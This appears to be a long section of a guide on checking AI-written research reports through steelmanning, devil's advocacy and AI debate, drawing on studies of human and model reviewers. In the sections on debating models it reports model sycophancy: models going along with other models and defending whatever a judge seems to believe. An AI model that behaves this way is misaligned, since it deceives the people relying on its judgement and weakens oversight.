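The main danger is that a charitable reader supplies reasons the report never gave, and so accepts an unsupported claim. A logic textbook page from McGraw Hill gives an example of an invalid argument: if I am not thirsty, my food was unsalted; I am thirsty; so my food was salted. A reader could repair it by adding a premise linking thirst to salt, but the speaker probably just made a slip in logic, which the repair would hide.

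Govier makes the same objection to Adler's severe test. Once a critic has altered the premises, the test shows whether the conclusion follows from the new premises, which doesn't help someone judging the original argument.

Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call this kind of improvement an "iron man" and describe when it becomes a fallacy. In one of their cases, the interviewer Lesley Stahl pointed out to the politician Eric Cantor that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor denied it. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. That claim is much more defensible than Cantor's, and substituting it made Stahl's accurate criticism look mistaken. Similarly, if one reviewer correctly objects to (a) and another answers that staff who feel more productive probably are, an adjudicator might dismiss the objection.

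Aikin and Casey accept steelmanning in some cases. A teacher, for example, may reasonably improve a student's half-formed point to show how it could be better. They object when the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, or when improving it takes time that more important issues need, encourages more bad arguments, or misrepresents earlier critics. The objection about time matters in a long report, where a reviewer could spend an afternoon building a defence for one minor sentence.

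The safeguard is to record the report's wording, the source's evidence and the reviewer's additions separately, as the table does for three claims in the invented report.

| Report's wording | Source's evidence | Reviewer's addition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "output per worker rose 20%" | 20% of staff said that their output had improved | Staff who feel more productive probably are | Not enough material |
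| (b) the conclusion about the whole economy | Results from 40 volunteer firms, with no comparison group | The firms may be typical of other employers | Partly supported at best |
| (d) "sick leave fell by two thirds" | The same figure, for the same firms | Staff may book appointments on their free day | Supported |

The verdict depends only on the first two columns. If deleting the third column would change the verdict, the reviewer has been defending a claim that the report did not support. An addition may still be worth following up, but it is a guess until there is evidence for it. For example, someone could look for data on whether the 40 firms were typical and, if they were, add that to the report with a citation.

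### Experiments on people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether steelmanning helps people or language models find errors in a report. The closest evidence on people concerns a simpler exercise in which they consider the opposite of what they believe.

The research began with a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence on both sides. Each group found the evidence for its own side more convincing (Edwards, 1996). The study is better known for reporting that both groups became more extreme, but that result is weaker. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, the researchers asked participants only how they thought their views had changed, and later studies that measured actual change did not find polarisation. The uneven judgement of evidence is also more relevant to a reviewer.

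Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to reduce bias by prompting people to consider the opposite possibility. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants, one on how people assess new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. The prompts were either direct instructions or materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

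This suggests replacing "be fair" in a reviewer's instructions with a specific question, such as "Would I accept this source if it had reported the opposite result?" But a less biased reviewer does not necessarily find more errors, and later results for similar exercises are mixed.

In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor, a starting figure that tends to pull later ratings upwards. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It did not significantly change their ratings for service. The effects on cost and future use were small, about a third of a standard deviation, and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

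In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to checking a report. They gave 293 current and future German police officers the facts of a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. Participants either named the likeliest suspect or outlined two possible scenarios. They then read new evidence that this man could hardly have reached the park in time. Some had to list ways the evidence supported their first answer, and others had to list ways it contradicted that answer.

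Looking for contradictions made no difference to how guilty participants thought the man was, but there may have been little bias to remove. In a pilot with 36 people, his average guilt rating was 51 out of 100, not clearly higher than the 41 for an unknown person. Participants who looked for contradictions did more often propose next steps for the investigation that aimed to disprove a theory.

Lenz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by O'Brien, in which telling people to try to disprove their first hypothesis reduced bias but asking them only to think of alternatives did not. Reviewers therefore have a reason to search for evidence after writing down the rival conclusion, since the search is probably the part that helps.

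It is also unclear why considering the opposite works when it does. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible mechanisms that don't involve reading the evidence any better. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and move towards the middle. Either would lower a reviewer's confidence in sound claims as well as faulty ones, which is also a risk with pre-mortems.

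### Whether language models stay charitable

A language model told to state the strongest case may not do it. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested this in a system that evaluates political statements by giving separate models a critical, a balanced and a charitable role. The charitable model has to look for supporting evidence and for what is legitimate in a statement. The test used 30 English and 30 German statements, including the claim that a 32-hour week on full pay raises productivity in the long run.

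For each statement, the charitable model received a fact check and wrote five assessments. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified each text as critical, balanced or charitable by asking whether it tried to legitimise the statement, delegitimise it or neither. Dietrich scored the roles as −1, 0 and +1 and measured the average distance between the assigned role and the one the text displayed:

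expected drift distance = (1/*N*) Σ |*r*<sub>displayed</sub> − *r*<sub>assigned</sub>|

A score of 0 means every text kept to its role. A charitable model that always wrote critical texts would score 2. Three other measures covered the direction of drift, how often failures went all the way to the critical role, and how much the displayed role varied.

The system's ordinary instructions gave the fact check priority over the role. Under them, only 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts on the English statements were charitable, while 46% were critical. Dietrich then told the model to look for a valid core even when the fact check contradicted the statement. This raised the charitable share to 39%, with a drift distance of 0.99. Mistral Large did better in the same role, with a charitable share of 67% and a drift distance of 0.44. About 60% of Claude's failures were outright critical texts, compared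 with about 30% of Mistral's.

The failures depended heavily on the factual quality of the statement, which each model also scored. The table shows how often each model stayed charitable at each score under the revised instructions.

| Model's score for factual quality | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (verified) | 100% of 4 texts | No texts |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% of 40 | 95% of 57 |
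| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% of 35 | 58% of 55 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% of 71 | 31% of 32 |

Dietrich concludes that contradicting facts set an absolute lower limit, below which a model can't stay charitable. That is true of Claude in this test, but Mistral stayed charitable in almost a third of such cases. Mistral also classified its own texts, which may have biased the results in its favour. Because the model that wrote each text also chose the score, the table partly reflects each model's consistency with itself.

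Changing the fact checker gives a more independent test, but the results are less consistent. On the German statements, Perplexity's fact checks contained more contradictions than Gemini's (2.5 per statement against 1.3), and Claude's charitable share fell from 48% to 33%. The change made no significant difference to Claude's share on the English statements, or to Mistral's in either language.

This behaviour is appropriate when a model is restating the report's own claim, since it should stop defending the claim once the source contradicts it. But when the model is stating the rival case, the same tendency could lead it to attack the rival view in a section meant to give that view's best defence. Even a model that keeps to the role may write a weaker case for a view it would not otherwise take. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports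 that models argue less persuasively for such views, though a more persuasive case is not necessarily more accurate.

A cautious reviewer could therefore have the model write the rival case before giving the model the report's evidence, then ask a different model Dietrich's question about whether the text defends or attacks the view. Nobody has tested this procedure on research reports.

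## Devil's advocacy: arguing against the report's conclusion

Devil's advocacy assigns someone to argue against the report's conclusion, since a reviewer can state a rival case fairly and still leave nobody arguing for it. The name comes from the Catholic Church. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that from 1587 a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the candidate's miracles fraudulent. A "God's advocate" could argue in favour.

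Devil's advocacy is meant to stop people from agreeing too early. Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink*, a textbook page, defines groupthink as the tendency to accept information and ideas without analysing them critically. Reviewers of an AI-written report face a similar risk, because they all read the same fluent argument before forming a view of the evidence. They may correct individual sentences without asking whether the conclusion is right.

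### Procedure

1. Appoint an advocate who did not write the report.
2. Give the advocate the conclusion, the assumptions it depends on, the evidence for it, and the verdicts from the evidence check.
3. Have the advocate build the best case against the conclusion, searching outside the report as well as in it. Each point should identify the assumption it attacks and give evidence.
4. Have someone else reply to every point, by conceding it or answering it with evidence.
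5. Have an adjudicator decide whether to keep the conclusion, narrow it or remove it.

Reports rarely list their assumptions, so step 2 usually requires inferring them. One way is to ask what would have to be true for the evidence to establish the conclusion. The table shows a possible exchange about conclusion (b) of the invented report, that a four-day week raises productivity across the whole economy.

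| Assumption | Advocate's argument | Reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 firms resemble other employers | They volunteered, so they probably expected a shorter week to suit them | They came from several industries | Objection stands: volunteers from many industries are still volunteers |
| The shorter week caused the change | Business may have been improving everywhere, and there was no comparison group | Conceded | Objection stands |
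| An advantage for one firm would remain if every firm did the same | The firms may have attracted better staff because their competitors still worked five days | No evidence either way | Unresolved: the report can't assume it |

The adjudicator would remove the claim about the economy and keep a statement about what happened at the 40 firms. An adversarial reviewer working from a list of error types would probably have raised the first two objections. The third is less obvious because no error in any one sentence of the report would prompt it. A reviewer would find it by asking what must be true for the conclusion to hold.

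The role also gives the advocate a reason to search for the missing trial in (c), but it works poorly for individual claims. An advocate told to argue against (d), the correct sick-leave figure, has to object, and any objection will be a false alarm. It makes more sense to assign an advocate only to the main conclusions and leave whoever checks individual claims free to agree with them.

### Dialectical inquiry

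A devil's advocate only has to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger also has to defend a complete alternative, with its own assumptions and evidence, and the group compares the two.

For (b), the alternative might be that the firms gained because they cut meetings and reorganised their work to prepare for the change, so an employer could get the same benefit while keeping a five-day week. This gives the adjudicator something definite to compare with the report, but it takes more work because the alternative needs checking too, and the 40 firms provide no better evidence for it than for (b). A reviewer who only wants to know whether a conclusion is safe to rely on can usually stop at devil's advocacy. Dialectical inquiry is more useful when someone has to choose between two courses of action.

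### Experiments in favour of the method

Groups that use devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry generally make better decisions than groups that simply try to agree. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's 1986 experiment is one of the best-known examples. Schweiger and Sandberg tried to explain why in a follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989). They compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its members as individuals. Groups using either method did significantly better than their average member, while groups working by consensus did not, which suggests that arguing helped the groups use what their members already knew.

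According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment that compared both methods with an expert-based approach involving no structured conflict. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups using either of the other approaches. So the extra work of building a full alternative, as dialectical inquiry requires, doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

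### Experiments on real and assigned disagreement

Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. In a study begun in 1998, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer, which let the researchers replace the other members' messages with prepared ones. The participants all favoured low awards, under $150,000 on a scale that ran to more than $525,000.

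Each participant saw two others agree with them. Depending on the condition, the remaining member also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

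This is the evidence for the common warning that a devil's advocate can strengthen the view under attack. But Nemeth's account compares devil's advocacy with sincere dissent, so it doesn't show that people with a devil's advocate became more one-sided than people who heard no objection.

A second experiment tested whether a more convincing advocate would do better. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001) had groups of four discuss a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the dissenter's comments from a script. The accomplice played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, or one known to believe it.

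Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any version of the devil's advocate role. This was true even when the advocate was known to believe the argument and used the same words, so the only difference was that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

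*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied how people look for information, a task closer to checking a report. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. The study placed 201 employees and managers from various organisations in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement prevented the bias towards supporting information more effectively than devil's advocacy did, partly through its effect on the groups' confidence.

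A devil's advocate may work best alongside real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. The researchers measured escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Escalation fell in groups whose members had initially disagreed and who also appointed a devil's advocate.

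These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The favourable ones compared a devil's advocate with consensus or uncontested expert advice, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared one with a person who really disagreed. An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. The 2009 result is also compatible with this, and may have occurred because the role made people who already had doubts feel free to voice them.

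A review team should therefore ask all its members what they think of the conclusion before discussing it. If someone already doubts it, that person should argue against it, preferably without being called a devil's advocate. If nobody does, assigning someone the role is a reasonable second choice.

These experiments measured the quality of decisions, the number of ideas, the direction of people's thoughts, or the information people chose to look at, but none counted false claims. Someone who produces more balanced thoughts about a four-day week may still never open the survey behind (a).

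### A language model as the group's advocate

A person who keeps playing devil's advocate can become tiresome to work with and may argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people given the role struggled to argue points they didn't believe and raised superficial objections. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate to teams predicting risks. The teams examined information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

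*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that combined the devil's advocate role with two other kinds of help. In it, 138 groups of three people chose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw some facts about the candidates that the others didn't, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the right one only by pooling information. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best.

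All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the system's help (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). Because the system chose among its three kinds of message as the discussion went on, the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Groups with help also sent more messages expressing agreement. The aim was to delay agreement until members had shared the facts, so this isn't a failure.

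The system's timing is worth copying. It also used GPT-5 to score each kind of message from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment, and sent one only if its score exceeded 70. The score for devil's advocacy rose when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives or raising objections. A review team could bring in an advocate only when nobody has questioned the main conclusion. As with Klein's pre-mortems, the experiment gives less reason to expect help with omissions like (c), because each fact the groups needed was already known to at least one member.

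### What "authentic" can mean for a model

A language model told to disagree is playing a role, and a reader who knows this may discount its objections, as Nemeth's participants apparently did. One remedy is to give the adjudicator a list of objections with evidence, without identifying which ones came from an assigned advocate. Hiding the source should be easier with a model's written objections than with a colleague's remarks in a meeting.

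Authenticity can also mean that the model reached the opposite conclusion before anyone gave it a role. As a practical test of what a model "believes", Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each of 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145.

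A reviewer could adapt this test by giving several models the evidence on the four-day week without the report's conclusion, then asking each model several times what the evidence shows. A model that consistently reached a different conclusion would be the nearest thing to a sincere dissenter. Models can share the same mistakes, so their agreement wouldn't prove the conclusion right. Nobody has tested whether such a dissenter finds more errors in a report than a model assigned to disagree.

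The evidence on whether a model argues worse against its own view is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, models persuaded the judge less often when they argued against their own position, but GPT-5-chat rated those arguments higher than the same models' arguments for their own position, particularly for clarity and relevance. A model assigned to argue against its own view may therefore still write a good case. The models also preferred to defend whatever the judge seemed likely to believe, even when it contradicted their own position, so the advocate's instructions should not reveal what the adjudicator thinks.

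Models seem to attack a statement more readily than they defend one. In Dietrich's test of assigned roles, 80% of the texts from the critical role were critical, and models kept to the charitable role far less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critical role and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the charitable one, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. The critic tended to abandon its role when a statement was well supported. When asked to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which mainstream economists broadly accept, Gemini defended it in two of five attempts.

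If a model arguing against the report drops its objection to a true claim, it avoids a false alarm. But it may also drop the objection because the conclusion appeared often in its training data, and a widely repeated conclusion can be wrong. A model that drops its objection should have to cite the evidence that changed its answer.

Telling a model to be hostile changes its tone far more than its conclusion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The models were three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, the model received a friendly instruction, a hostile one or neither. The hostile instruction was to test each position hard and not agree without a substantive reason.

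Depending on the group, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the other model under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. Only 9 of 7,797 replies across all instructions reported strong disagreement. When models ended their part in a discussion, they still chose their starting answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. These questions have no correct answer, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake, but the result shows that a heated exchange between models is not evidence that either has reconsidered.

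Some models changed their reasons without changing their answers. In 46 of 55 cases where both sides of an exchange leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". A model that wrote a report might similarly accept every objection to its evidence and leave the conclusion as it was. Someone else should make the decision in step 5 and check that the conclusion still follows from the remaining evidence.

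On questions that have a right answer, too much agreement can cause errors. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied debates in which at least one model started with the right answer. The groups often failed to settle on it, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with others. The problem was better or worse depending on which models took part.

### VerifyAgent: opposed roles compared with a single critic

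The program VerifyAgent was an attempt to stop this slide into agreement by giving copies of one model opposed instructions. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, describes how it evaluates a research hypothesis:

1. It searches two databases of papers and turns the abstracts it finds into a list of claims.
2. It labels each claim supported, contested, refuted or unknown, and attaches a short quotation to every supported one.
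3. An Advocate looks for evidence that would support more of the claims. Separately, a Skeptic challenges those already labelled supported, looking for contrary results, weak methods and overgeneralisation.
4. An Arbitrator reads both cases and updates the labels.
5. If enough labels or confidence scores have changed, the program runs another round.

Despite the name, the Advocate argues in favour of the claims, and the Skeptic is the one playing devil's advocate.

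Eze tested the program on 40 hypotheses about language models, using DeepSeek-R1 32B in every role. VerifyAgent labelled 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary debate in which both sides had the same instructions. But a single critic that reviewed its own work once labelled 20.1%, so most of the apparent benefit of opposed roles came from comparing them with a weak baseline, the ordinary debate. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in contested claims.

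A contested claim isn't necessarily wrong, either. The 40 hypotheses had no answer key, so a higher share of contested claims could mean the Skeptic found more real problems or merely objected more. The closest thing to a test of accuracy was an automatic check of the supported claims against their quotations. It flagged 21.7% of these claims as ungrounded for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61).

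The instructions separated the two roles somewhat. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the Advocate's claims and the Skeptic's averaged 0.852, compared with 0.918 in the ordinary debate. But that average is still slightly above 0.85, the limit beyond which VerifyAgent treats similarity as a sign that the roles have collapsed into one and runs them again.

The rule for running another round has a flaw that matters for omissions. VerifyAgent calculates the share of claims that changed as

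Δ*B* = *m* / max(*n*<sub>before</sub>, *n*<sub>after</sub>)

where *m* is the number of existing claims whose label or confidence changed, and the two *n*s are the numbers of claims before and after the round. It stops when Δ*B* falls below 0.10. New claims don't count towards *m*. If a round turned up the missing trial in (c) and added it as a new claim without changing any of the others, Δ*B* would be 0 and the program would stop, just when it had found something worth pursuing.

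These results don't justify using three roles to review a report, because one critic told to look for contrary evidence did about as well.

### Debate before a judge

Devil's advocacy becomes a debate when both sides argue and a neutral judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They thought a false claim would be harder to defend convincingly than to refute, so a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone might still recognise the better argument.

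Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. An AI-written report is much like consultancy, because the reader gets only one side's case, from a writer that has already reached a conclusion.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on obscure facts about science and technology, such as how the United States regulated supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

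The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after a debate. The models in it had no beliefs planted in their instructions.

| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
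| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate raised their accuracy from somewhat below chance (50%) to somewhat above it. This corrected mistaken beliefs, but their judgement was still far from reliable. More confident people were more often right. Among human judges who had read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly, rising to 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

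Most of the models could already answer correctly, so debate had more chances to overturn a right answer than to fix a wrong one. A small model such as Gemma seems especially easy to talk out of a correct answer. Anyone using a model as adjudicator should record its verdict before it reads the arguments, then look closely at any verdict that changes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge model. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. A critic running on the same model then either agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic could agree, so this was not strictly devil's advocacy.

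They scored the judges with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it separately for correct and incorrect answers, then averaged the two, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. The table shows the gain over consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking instead of repeating what the others had written.

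| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

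Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither condition held where debate failed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. A language model labelled what counted as checking, and no human checked its labels.

Two cases show the difference. In one, a program was supposed to reject impossible requests but used too low a limit. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples given with the problem and approved the program. After the critic argued for a higher limit, the judge worked out the limit itself, built a new test case and found the error. In the other, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, but the gpt-oss judge dismissed the warning, wrongly claiming that the program had a special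 rule for zero.

Critics wrongly approved between 7% and 20% of all answers, depending on the pairing. In 85% to 100% of those approvals that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had accepted the solver's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. Critics invented objections less often, in 1–2% of decisions on puzzles and 3–11% on code, where they could write a plausible but wrong account of what a program did.

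A reviewer of (b) could easily make the framing mistake by asking whether 40 firms are enough but not whether volunteers can represent the economy. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the judge compare the two sides' framing before deciding and identify the check that would best distinguish them. For (b), that check is whether similar firms that kept a five-day week improved just as much.

More rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For Claude Opus, leaving out rebuttals cut the cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. The reply in step 4 is still worth having for a report, because the advocate may have missed a source or misread a sentence, but these results give little reason to add further replies.

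Opening the sources may matter more than the format of the critique. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, and the benefit shrank once the judge could read it too. Debate helps a judge partly by supplying evidence that the two sides quote. An adjudicator who opens the survey and the study of the 40 firms gets that evidence without depending on either side to quote it fairly.

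## Choosing reviewers: what language models catch that people miss, and the reverse

People and language models tend to miss different errors, so the choice of reviewer partly determines which errors remain in the report.

### How many errors people find

Researchers usually judge language models against expert human reviewers, who find fewer errors than many readers would expect. In three trials, researchers inserted errors into a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers reported. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, summarise the results:

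- Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested 221 reviewers at a general medical journal. They found two of eight weaknesses on average, and 16% found none.
- Baxt and colleagues (1998) tested 203 reviewers, who found about a third of ten major errors. Of these reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.
- Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 522 reviewers, who found 2.6 of nine major errors on average. Short training packages helped only modestly.

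The 68% is the most worrying figure for someone checking a research report. Two thirds of these reviewers missed a gap that takes judgement more than patience to notice, even though such work might seem to suit people. Fault (b) in the invented four-day-week report, the conclusion about the whole economy, is an error of this kind.

More training probably won't solve the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which measures aimed at reviewers improved review quality by only 0.20 standard deviations.

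In recent tests of adversarial review, the best AI systems found about 60% to 80% of planted errors, at least twice the rate of journal reviewers in some trials. But the manuscripts and errors were different. Journal reviewers also have to consider whether a paper is new and important, while the highest-scoring models had instructions to look for errors. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same claims to check.

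### Specialists and a model checking the same claims

Huang and colleagues made that comparison on AI-written reports when they built DeepFact-Bench. They recruited PhD students who had each published a first-author paper in the relevant field, such as public health or control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three deep research systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. About a quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

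Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. They then saw a model's verdicts and reasons, and decided whether to change their own verdicts. They knew that they and the model could both be wrong, but not how accurate the model was. The table shows how often each side was right and what the specialists did next.

| Specialist's first verdict | Model's verdict | Share of claims | Specialist's final verdict |
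|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | Right on all of them |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | Corrected on 22.4%, still wrong on 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | Still right on 13.3%, misled on 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | Still wrong on all of them |

These totals match the first of three rounds, which used GPT-4.1 in a general-purpose research agent. The model got about 73% of the claims right, and the specialists reached 80.4% after seeing its verdicts. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and rejected 19 of the 23 mistaken verdicts that could have misled them. So they were much better at judging an existing argument about a claim than at investigating the claim from scratch. After two more rounds with DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that searches beyond a report's citations, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

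Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, whereas most claims in an ordinary report are sound. A checker who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the specialists or GPT-4.1 alone. The specialists' low score therefore came mostly from accepting false claims. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. In an ordinary report, a larger share of the model's objections would be false alarms, and the specialists would have more chances to be misled.

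The same specialists also saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked its work without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from rechecking alone. But the model's disagreements did help the specialists focus their rechecking. The number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the three later rounds, which took about a third of the total expert time.

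Before the main study, the team tried checking reports themselves and found that a specialist in one area of language-model research was slower and less accurate in a neighbouring area. Accuracy also fell during long sessions, and senior researchers were often less familiar with fine details than current PhD students. A report on shorter working weeks therefore needs a reviewer who knows that literature, not just any economist, and the reviewer should check the most important claims first, before tiring.

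Working with a model doesn't always help people find errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science study, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little supervision.

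Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, compared with 91% for AI-assisted teams and 37% for AI-led teams. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams. The events took place in 2024, so the figures for AI-led teams are badly out of date. The assisted teams' lower detection of major errors is still a useful warning, because it may have come from how people used the tool as well as from the tool's ability.

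Huang's specialists gave their own verdicts before seeing the model's, while the assisted teams in the other study had ChatGPT from the start. Neither study tested whether the order matters, but recording a verdict first takes little effort and shows whether the model changed the reviewer's mind.

### Reviews of Nature-family papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers. It covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, using the official human reviews of the original manuscripts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published reviews.

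Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and decided whether those with at least some significance came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows the averages, and the last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well evidenced.

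| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistaken criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were mistaken or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated reviewer's. But the models' correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer.

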